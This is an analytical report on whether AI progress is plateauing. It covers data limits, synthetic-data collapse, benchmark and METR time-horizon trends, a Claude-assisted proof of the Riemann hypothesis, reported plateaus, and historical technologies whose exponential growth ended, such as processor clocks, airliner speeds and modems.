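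Reinforcement learning in general has no such boundary. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and reached superhuman level by learning only from games against itself. Go is easier to explore than language, because a player chooses among at most 361 points and the program always learns who won. The disputed results therefore concern one way of training language models, and they leave open what a longer or better version of it could achieve.

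### Running out of human text

Larger models need more text under the Chinchilla rule, and the supply of human writing is limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that public human writing amounts to about 300 trillion useful tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It expected developers to be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. A 2022 version had predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026.

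A rough calculation gives a similar date. If training computation grows fourfold a year and developers divide it evenly between model size and text, the amount of text doubles every year. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022. Reaching 300 trillion from there would take between seven and eight doublings, or until about 2030.

The shortage of text would matter little under the 2022 version of the Chinchilla formula. With 300 trillion tokens, limited text adds 0.04 to the loss, or 0.01 with the later constants. However, the experiments used at most 500 billion tokens, so these estimates extrapolate to 600 times as much data. A small difference in average loss can also correspond to a large difference in ability.

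Developers can reuse text to some extent. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text. The benefit then shrank, and by about 40 times it was almost gone. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for some repetition, so reusing text doesn't extend the supply much further.

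### Training on text that models have written

Models can produce unlimited text, but training them on it carelessly makes them worse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

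Rare things disappear first. If a word makes up one in every thousand words, a sample of a thousand words has a 37% chance of missing it. A model that learns only from a sample without the word will never use it, and neither will its successors.

The experiment replaced nearly all of the human text each time, which no developer needs to do. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data, performance fell much less. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) went further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* and added each generation's text to everything that came before. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates instead, the error never exceeds the first generation's by more than a factor of

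1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

In their experiments with language models, performance also declined when new text replaced the old and stayed stable when the new text was added to the old.

Some experiments have gone beyond avoiding collapse and used synthetic data to improve training. Kang and colleagues (2025) trained over a thousand models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. At the larger data budgets, models reached the same loss five to ten times faster when a third of their training text was web pages rewritten by a model than when they trained on ordinary web pages alone. Training only on rewritten pages was no better than training on ordinary ones, and training only on artificial textbooks gave worse results on many kinds of text.

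The best results come from fields where a program can check the answers. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned from 100 million computer-generated geometry problems and proofs. In 2024 it solved 25 of 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, nearly as many as an average gold medallist. Checking removes mistakes that the next model would otherwise learn. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome the shortage fairly smoothly by training on data that AI systems generate as they act in simulations and in the real world.

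The supply of human text is a resource limit on models that learn mainly by reading. Other sources of data can replace it quickly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check millions of attempts a day. Replacing it will take longer in a field like medicine, where new data has to come from experiments.

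## Measured progress of leading AI systems and the reported plateaus

Scaling experiments follow one kind of model at a time, but companies change the design of their leading systems whenever they find something better. If machine intelligence as a whole had reached a limit, the best systems would have stopped improving regardless of their design. They are still improving by the broadest measures available, but several tests have become too easy to measure further progress, and the systems do far worse in everyday research work than their test results suggest.

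### The record since GPT-4

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 142.3 for o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason step by step, in December 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra it rose by almost 16 points a year, so there was no sign of slowing.

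METR's time horizons also kept rising. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT), four minutes for GPT-4, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.7 months on average. The recent pace seems faster, though estimates differ. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic are about four months.

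Scores on some individual tests rose even more abruptly. When Epoch introduced FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version 14 months later.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best model available at the benchmark's release in March 2026 scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September.

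The resources going into AI rose too. If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year throughout, as Genewein and colleagues report, those of September 2026 used about 130 times as much computation as those of March 2023. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Because leading systems improved while spending grew very fast, the record can't show whether they would have improved without that growth.

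The newest models continue to score higher, mostly by their makers' own figures. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that it scored 5.2 percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI chose the test, but a lower cost is also an improvement, even without a higher score.

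### Why "exponential" depends on the unit

Three of these models appear in both the ECI and METR's series:

| Model | Released | ECI | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours |

The ECI rose by 24 points, roughly in a straight line, while the time horizon multiplied by 45. Each doubling of the horizon corresponded to an average gain of 4.4 points on the index. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every three and a half months, close to what METR and others have measured. The two series are therefore consistent measures of these models' progress, even though one looks linear and the other exponential.

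The same thing happens inside the ECI. Epoch assumes that a model with capability *C* gets a score of

1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where *a* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Suppose *C* rises by the same amount every year, and that each rise multiplies the model's odds of answering a question correctly by ten. If the odds start at 1 to 10, the score goes from 9% to 50%, 91% and 99%. Capability has risen in a straight line, the odds have grown exponentially, and the score has shot up and then flattened. All three describe the same model on the same questions.

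Whether computation brought diminishing returns depends on how progress is measured. If the computation used in the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, it increased about 57-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The time horizon increased 180-fold, so returns were increasing on that measure. On the ECI, each doubling of computation added roughly the same number of points, so returns were diminishing.

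So neither the straight line nor the exponential is much evidence of how close a limit is. But if new systems were no better than old ones, the ECI, the odds and the time horizon would all go flat together, whatever their units. Nobody has recorded such a halt on a test that still had room for higher scores.

### Tests that run out before the systems do

Lee reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed so many of the hardest tasks in METR's suite that the confidence interval for its time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress. Lee concludes that nobody knows whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

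In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at "at least 16 hours" and warned that its task suite could not measure reliably beyond that. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes the excitement that followed despite the warning. If METR had kept the old suite, every later model would also have scored "at least 16 hours", and a careless reader could have mistaken the flat line for a limit on AI.

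The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that there was plenty of room left, because Mythos had reached the end of the suite only at a 50% success rate, a low bar for anyone who has to rely on the work. He has a point, since the measured horizon shrinks sharply when a higher success rate is required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, and extending it suggests a horizon of about two minutes at 95%, though this is a long extrapolation.

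Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, one of the harshest critiques of the method, grants that models improve at a similar rate at 80% success. He mainly objects that the tasks are unrealistic because a computer scores them, they don't involve working with others, and few of them penalize mistakes. METR itself had already listed these differences from real work.

Tests can also contain errors that make a perfect score impossible. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of them that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A flawless programmer who didn't know what the faulty checks expected would score about 84%, so models approaching that score would have seemed to reach a plateau. A model could score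 higher if it had already seen the expected answers, and the audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. In June 2026 Epoch dealt with errors in 42% of the problems in another test, FrontierMath.

Sometimes the software around a model causes the shortfall. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with a standard *harness*, the program that shows the model each game and carries out its moves. On the same day it scored 99.9% with another harness, which uses features designed by OpenAI to manage what information stays available to the model. The first score is the fair one for comparing companies, but the second shows that the model was able to score 37 points higher.

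METR has since added harder tasks. They would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the update on 20 November, and the rest of its title says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

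### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Unsolved problems are a useful supplement to benchmarks because their answers can't be in the training data. On the same day as METR's update, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. About a month earlier, AI models had apparently disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a far less famous problem.

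Bernhard Riemann posed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. His zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ..., which mathematicians extend to values of *s* where the sum has no finite value. The function is zero at the negative even numbers, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros are complex numbers with real part ½. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the best simple formula overestimates this by 38,263. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error at a trillion must be below about 1.1 million, and the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted.

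Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He proposed combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and steered Claude towards a similar situation for the zeta function. By his account, Claude then "far outpaced" him. He published the result as a Lean library of about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, which is too much for anyone to check by reading.

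The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. The communities first had to establish that the proof library proved the right statement. Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, already contained an expert-vetted definition of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people then compiled the proof library and got the same exported proof, which several separately written programs checked step by step. Two of those programs have been proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound.

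*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs the checks at MIT. The log shows that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge had not added an unproved assumption. Two older versions of the checking programs stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof because they didn't support one construction in it, but a newer version of one of them accepted the proof. Sutherland also notes that the library proves a generalised hypothesis, but only for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

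It would now be very surprising if the proof were wrong. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, who was thrilled but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, hasn't decided whether its rules allow an award. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof by more than 99%, to 76,000 lines.

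Few people expected this so soon. Mowshowitz writes that the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was for the 2040s in July and for 2035 shortly before the announcement. He also cites the mathematician Terence Tao, who said 35 days before the proof that the problem needed something beyond current AI and might be solved around 2050. If there is a ceiling on what machines can do in mathematics, it is higher than most informed people had guessed. But mathematics is unusually favourable to machines because a computer can check every step of an attempt. Alpöge also helped choose the direction, so the proof doesn't measure what Claude can do alone.

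### Slower progress in real work

Most work has no automatic checker like Lean, which verifies mathematical proofs. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did poorly on them. The models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

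In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and technologist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have published about how their own staff use AI, looking at the length of task that AI completes with 80% success. For the benchmark figure, he converts recent models' ECI scores into METR horizons, which gives 26.7 hours for the best model of early September. He reports that this is 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the one for Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

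That comparison is between the best model available and whatever the companies were using. When Naam matches the models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. The forecasts in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025 in which AI soon surpasses people, come out more than 110 times too high. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or METR's trend would predict.

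Naam's conversion goes well past the point where METR trusts its own measurements, and any error in it grows exponentially. But such an error probably can't explain the whole gap. At 4.4 ECI points per doubling, a factor of 33 is about 22 points, more than the entire rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

Impossible tasks could also partly explain the low internal figures, an objection Naam lists among those he has received. People at work sometimes ask for things that can't be done, or describe them so badly that nobody could succeed. If this were true of 15% of requests, to pick a number, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the curve for Claude Opus 4.5, this alone would shorten the horizon from 27 minutes to two and a half, a factor of nearly 11. But impossible requests would lower the horizon without stopping its growth, so they explain the slow growth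 since June less well.

People also change what they ask of models as the models improve. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's researchers gave their agents longer and more complex tasks during 2026. Measured success rates still generally rose between January and August in several categories of difficulty. Agents rarely did high-level planning, and people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI had announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its systems worked at the level of a research intern, so it wasn't claiming that they could work without supervision.

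METR found a similar weakness in an experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already excellent record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when checked. The newer GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimated very roughly that people spend $2,500 for each 1% improvement, so the best models were competitive at small budgets, but people still did better with larger ones.

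These results show that a long time horizon on METR's tasks is a poor guide to how much real work an AI system can take over. They are not evidence that AI has stopped improving, because the newer models succeeded at the speedrun where older ones had failed, and the internal horizon grew even in Naam's comparison.

### Signs of acceleration inside Anthropic

Naam finds less progress than the charts imply, but METR found more at Anthropic, where it examined internal data and interviewed about 15 staff over 11 weeks. It reported that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. The blogger Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI stands for recursive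 self-improvement, AI that builds its own successors.

METR thinks Anthropic's use of AI in its own research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for this. Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If the pace of progress only doubled, either those estimates are far too high or most of the gain is lost while people wait for experiments and decisions.

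The acceleration is clear only when METR includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. The data from public models alone is also consistent with a single jump with Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. People who track only released products may therefore notice a plateau months late, or miss it.

METR also looked directly for signs of an approaching limit and saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Few outsiders have had such good access to this kind of evidence, but others can't check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic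 co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details would help competitors go faster. METR also said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more data came in.

Naam (2026) doubts that the acceleration will feed on itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, written before METR's report, he estimates that the effect of AI on its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger for that to happen. He isn't predicting a plateau either, since he still expects AI to progress extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology.

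### Four reported plateaus

Several times during these years, people have announced that AI was reaching a limit. Most of these claims concerned a single method, and some were too vague to be proven wrong.

In March 2022 Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". GPT-4 came out a year later, and nearly all the progress described above followed. A prediction that systems based on deep learning would stop improving would have been plainly wrong, but Marcus says the essay was about the limits of "pure scaling", making language models larger without changing anything else. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus restates his claim as a prediction that scaling alone would not lead to human-level general intelligence. He attributes many of the recent gains to tools such as code interpreters, which he had long recommended combining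 with neural networks.

Companies never tested his version of the claim, because they increased scale and added new methods at the same time. It also has no deadline or agreed definition of general intelligence. Altman's remark, which Marcus quotes, was only a bet that researchers would find another architecture as big an improvement as the transformer. Expecting a better design doesn't require believing that the current one has stopped improving.

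In late 2024, The Information reported in *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Around the same time, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had levelled off. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to a muted reception.

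This claim was about one stage of training, and it may well have been right about developers' gains at the time. Overall capability kept rising because o1 and its successors improved through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Epoch's data even shows faster progress after April 2024. This episode fits well with Ge and colleagues' suggestion that one technology levelled off while another took over. It is less clear whether pre-training reached a lasting limit. In late 2026 OpenAI published a record of its base models' *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain they are about the next token. Mowshowitz discusses OpenAI's proposal to use this measure to track progress in *AI #197*, and in his previous post he reports that perplexity had improved over time.

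GPT-5's release in August 2025 revived talk that AI progress was hitting a wall. Landymore recalls in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that it made only marginal gains on benchmarks over its predecessor, and that many users liked talking to it less. Those complaints were about one product. On the ECI, GPT-5 scored almost eight points above o1, released eight months earlier, and 24 points above GPT-4. OpenAI had released other models in between, so each step looked small even though the total gain was large. Google's Gemini 3 restored some confidence in November 2025.

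Landymore also quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who saw "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall" because of an unforeseen difficulty. Bengio considered this the less likely scenario and set no date for it, so continued progress since then doesn't count much against his forecast.

The latest report of this kind comes from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the edition of 10 November 2026. The panel concluded that scaling was running short of new high-quality data and that computation for the leading models cost too much. It expected further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, so it was again describing the limits of one method, scaling.

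METR had just reported that it saw no such bottleneck in data or computation at Anthropic for the coming year. Both findings could be true, since a company can replace human text with other data, and a few developers can pay for what most can't afford. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came ten days after the panel's report, is also consistent with it, because Claude may have found the proof through the kind of longer reasoning that the panel expected to matter. A real test would be to train a much larger model on plenty of fresh data and see whether it did any better on tests that still left room for improvement.

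## Earlier technologies whose exponential growth ended

Many technologies have improved exponentially for decades and then stopped. Processor clocks, airliners and telephone modems all stopped getting faster, each for a different reason, and only the modems had come close to a proved limit.

### Processor clock speeds

A processor works in steps timed by a clock, so a faster clock allows more steps a second. Intel's 386 chip, released in 1985, ran at 16 million cycles a second (16 megahertz). By 2001 Intel's chips had reached 2 gigahertz, 125 times as fast, doubling in speed about every 2.3 years. At that pace, a chip made in 2026 would run at more than 3,000 gigahertz, but the fastest desktop chips reach about 6 gigahertz, and only in short bursts.

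The growth depended on a rule that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described in 1974. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former length and lower the voltage by the same factor. The energy needed for one switch is proportional to the transistor's capacity to hold charge, which falls to 0.7, and to the square of the voltage, which falls to 0.49, so it falls to 0.34 of what it was. The transistor also switches 1.43 times as fast, so its power use falls to 0.34 × 1.43, or 0.49. Its area also falls to 0.49, so each square millimetre of the chip gives off no more heat than before. For about 30 years, engineers could make chips denser and faster without making them much harder to cool.

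Dennard scaling ended when chipmakers could no longer lower the voltage as they shrank transistors. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor of any size needs at least 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold, so one run at too low a voltage never switches off properly. *Dennard scaling*, a post on the blog The Shape of Code, puts the practical minimum at around 1 volt. It adds that current also leaked through the insulating layer inside each transistor once that layer was less than seven atoms thick. If a transistor shrinks to half its area but its voltage stays the same, it uses as much power as before, so the heat per square millimetre doubles.

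In 1999, Shekhar Borkar of Intel warned that rising clock speeds were pushing heat beyond manageable limits, according to KubeDojo's *The Multicore Wall*. A year later, Intel nevertheless introduced a design meant to keep clock speeds climbing, which it hoped would eventually reach 10 gigahertz. Early samples of a planned successor, Tejas, used about 150 watts at only 2.8 gigahertz, and Intel cancelled it in May 2004. The end of the growth is hard to date exactly. *The Multicore Wall* reports that growth visibly flattened in 2003, the chip company Rambus puts the breakdown of Dennard's rule between 2005 and 2007, and *Dennard scaling* reports that clock speeds rose until 2007.

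Clock speeds stopped rising because removing heat from one kind of transistor was expensive and difficult, not because they had reached a hard limit. Hobbyists who cool chips with liquid helium have run them at over 9 gigahertz, and the chips of 2005 still used many thousands of times more energy per switch than Landauer's principle requires.

Total computation kept growing because engineers could still fit more transistors on a chip. In 2005 Intel and AMD began selling desktop chips with two processors. Such a chip could do at most about 25 billion calculations a second. An Nvidia H100 has a slower clock but does about 40,000 times as many, though at lower precision and using several times the electrical power. Extra processors only help with work that a computer can divide into parts and do at the same time. Training a neural network is very easy to divide, so the end of faster clocks did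 AI little harm.

### Airliner speeds

The Douglas DC-3, the leading airliner of the late 1930s, cruised at about 180 knots (333 kilometres an hour). The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, had a specified cruising speed of 525 knots (972 kilometres an hour). If speeds had kept rising by the same percentage each year, an airliner of 2026 would fly at around 26,600 kilometres an hour, almost fast enough to orbit the Earth.

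Airliners have become slightly slower. MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* put their cruising speeds at 480 to 510 knots in 2009, and these have hardly changed since. Mark Drela, an MIT aeronautics professor, explained there that the main reason is fuel. Newer engines send up to 93% of their air around the turbine instead of through it, which saves fuel but works best at lower speeds. A slower plane's wings also don't need to be swept back as sharply, so the plane can be smaller, lighter and cheaper.

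The magazine Slate calculates that flying 10% faster takes 21% more energy, because drag rises roughly with the square of speed. Fuel makes up about 35% of a flight's cost, so this would add about 7% to the total. Crews make up another 30%, and a flight that took 9% less time would save about 3% of the total if their pay depended only on hours flown. The airline would pay around 4.6% more to save passengers half an hour on a six-hour flight. The actual increase is larger near the speed of sound, about 570 knots at cruising height, where drag rises much more steeply.

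Concorde carried passengers at just over twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and military jets had flown faster still. But many countries banned supersonic flight over land because of the noise, and few people could afford the tickets. Airliner speed therefore stopped rising at a level that suited airlines and their passengers, well below what aircraft could do. It could rise again if fuel prices or the law changed, without any new physics.

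### Telephone modems and Shannon's limit

Modems, which send data over telephone lines as sound, did run into a proved limit. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that any noisy channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry information with as few errors as anyone likes. For a channel with evenly spread random noise, the maximum in bits per second is

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

*B* is the *bandwidth*, the range of frequencies the channel carries, and *S*/*N* is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. A telephone line carried frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, so *B* was about 3,100 hertz. On a good line, the signal was around 35 decibels stronger than the noise, or about 3,160 (10^3.5) times as powerful. The base-2 logarithm of 1 + 3,160 is about 11.6, and multiplying that by 3,100 gives about 36,000 bits a second.

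To see why the formula works, imagine the data sent as pulses of different heights. A channel with a bandwidth of 3,100 hertz can carry 6,200 independent pulses a second. With this much noise, the receiver can tell apart about 56 heights, so each pulse carries 5.8 bits, and 6,200 × 5.8 is again about 36,000 bits a second. Doubling the power of the signal would add only 3,100 bits a second.

Modems approached this limit through a series of inventions. According to 3am Systems' *Dial-up modem technology primer*, modems using the V.22bis standard of 1984 sent 600 symbols a second in each direction. Each symbol had 16 possible states and so carried four bits, giving 2,400 bits a second. The V.32 standard let both modems use the whole line at once by subtracting each modem's own echo from what it received. This allowed 2,400 symbols and 9,600 bits a second. Better error-correcting codes then allowed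 more states per symbol.

According to *V.34*, a trade article from 1994, most members of the committee behind the next standard thought 28,800 bits a second was a stretch for dial-up lines when they set out to reach it. Tests showed that most calls could reach that speed. ITU (1994), the first version of the standard from the UN's telecommunications agency, allowed 28,800, and ITU (1996) raised this to 33,600, which is 93% of the limit for a 35-decibel line.

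Within two years, modems on the same telephone wires were receiving 56,000 bits a second. This was consistent with Shannon's theorem because the channel had changed. Telephone exchanges by then converted each call into 8,000 eight-bit numbers a second, and rounding the sound to the nearest number caused much of the noise. Internet providers had digital connections to the network, so they could send the numbers directly and avoid the rounding. Uploads were still rounded, and at first they stayed at 33,600 bits a second.

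Broadband also used more than the old bandwidth. The copper wire to a house can carry frequencies far above 3,400 hertz, but the telephone network's equipment had cut them off. An early broadband line used frequencies up to about 1.1 million hertz. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 decibels throughout, Shannon's formula would allow nearly 13 million bits a second. The actual ratio varies with frequency and the length of the wire, and the first services offered up to 8 million. Optical fibre later raised the limit much further.

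Shannon's limit is a resource limit that depends on bandwidth and signal strength. No modem design could have beaten it on the old channel. But people wanted faster internet connections, and they could switch to a different channel without violating the theorem.

### Long exponentials as a series of S-curves

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that a long exponential is a series of logistic curves, in which each technique grows quickly and levels off, and then a better one takes over. For computing, he listed electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits.

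If a new technique arrives every ten years with a ceiling ten times as high as the last, performance grows about tenfold a decade for as long as new techniques keep arriving. If each ceiling is higher by a fixed amount instead, growth is linear. If the techniques arrive further apart each time, growth slows. Long-run exponential growth depends on when the next technique arrives and how good it is, which the shape of each technique's performance curve doesn't explain.

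It is also too easy to find such a pattern in past data. A logistic curve has three adjustable numbers, which set its height, steepness and midpoint date. Four curves have twelve, enough to fit almost any rising line. Someone fitting them can always explain a continued rise by adding a fifth curve, and a halt by leaving it out. A test of the idea would have to name the measure in advance and predict when the present technique will level off and how far the next will go.

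Airliners give good reason to doubt that a technology's growth will continue. Jets replaced propellers, and supersonic airliners seemed to be the next step, but the only two types that carried passengers, Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144, both left service without a successor. Whether growth has ended also depends on the measure. Growth in processor clock speeds ended in about 2005, but calculations per chip have kept growing.

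In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives the example of the world's population, which once grew faster than exponentially. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a well-known model from 1960, it became infinite in 2026. It is now about 8.3 billion, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Growth slowed mainly because people chose to have fewer children, long before they ran out of room.

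### Whether ideas get harder to find

Exponential growth may take increasing effort to sustain before it ends. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares the number of researchers in various fields with the progress they made. It defines *research productivity* as the growth rate divided by research effort. Keeping chip density doubling about every two years took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity halved roughly every ten years.

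They found similar declines almost everywhere they looked. Thorstad adds other examples, including drug research. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved over 40 new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute what such figures mean. They point out that Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from economic growth, which also depends on regulation, competition and much else. Fort and colleagues counted patents instead, using census records of all private American firms with employees. From 1977 to 2017, patents per dollar of research rose. They fell among firms listed on the stock market, but those firms' share of patents also shrank, from 63% to 55%. The link between a firm's new patents and its growth in sales per worker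 held steady, while other influences on growth got worse.

Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas. Their criticism is strongest for the economy as a whole, where many things affect growth. It is weaker for the chip figure, because Bloom and colleagues measured density itself, and each doubling took more people than the one before.

### Thorstad's argument against an intelligence explosion

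In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, which could do the same in turn. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". In one extreme version, a model by Nick Bostrom that Thorstad describes, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

Thorstad argues that there is too little evidence for the fast growth over many orders of magnitude that an intelligence explosion would require. He doesn't claim that an explosion is physically impossible, and he grants for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence. Falling research productivity is one of his main reasons. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the remaining fish are the deepest and most cautious, and replacing the people with machines wouldn't make those fish any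 easier to catch.

He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can run infinitely fast but the remaining tenth can't speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Building a chip factory or a power station may be part of that tenth.

A third argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call today's computers 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad wrote that nobody had proposed a plausible measure of performance that kept growing exponentially. METR's time horizons have since grown even faster than training computation, which weakens this argument, although they measure only certain kinds of task.

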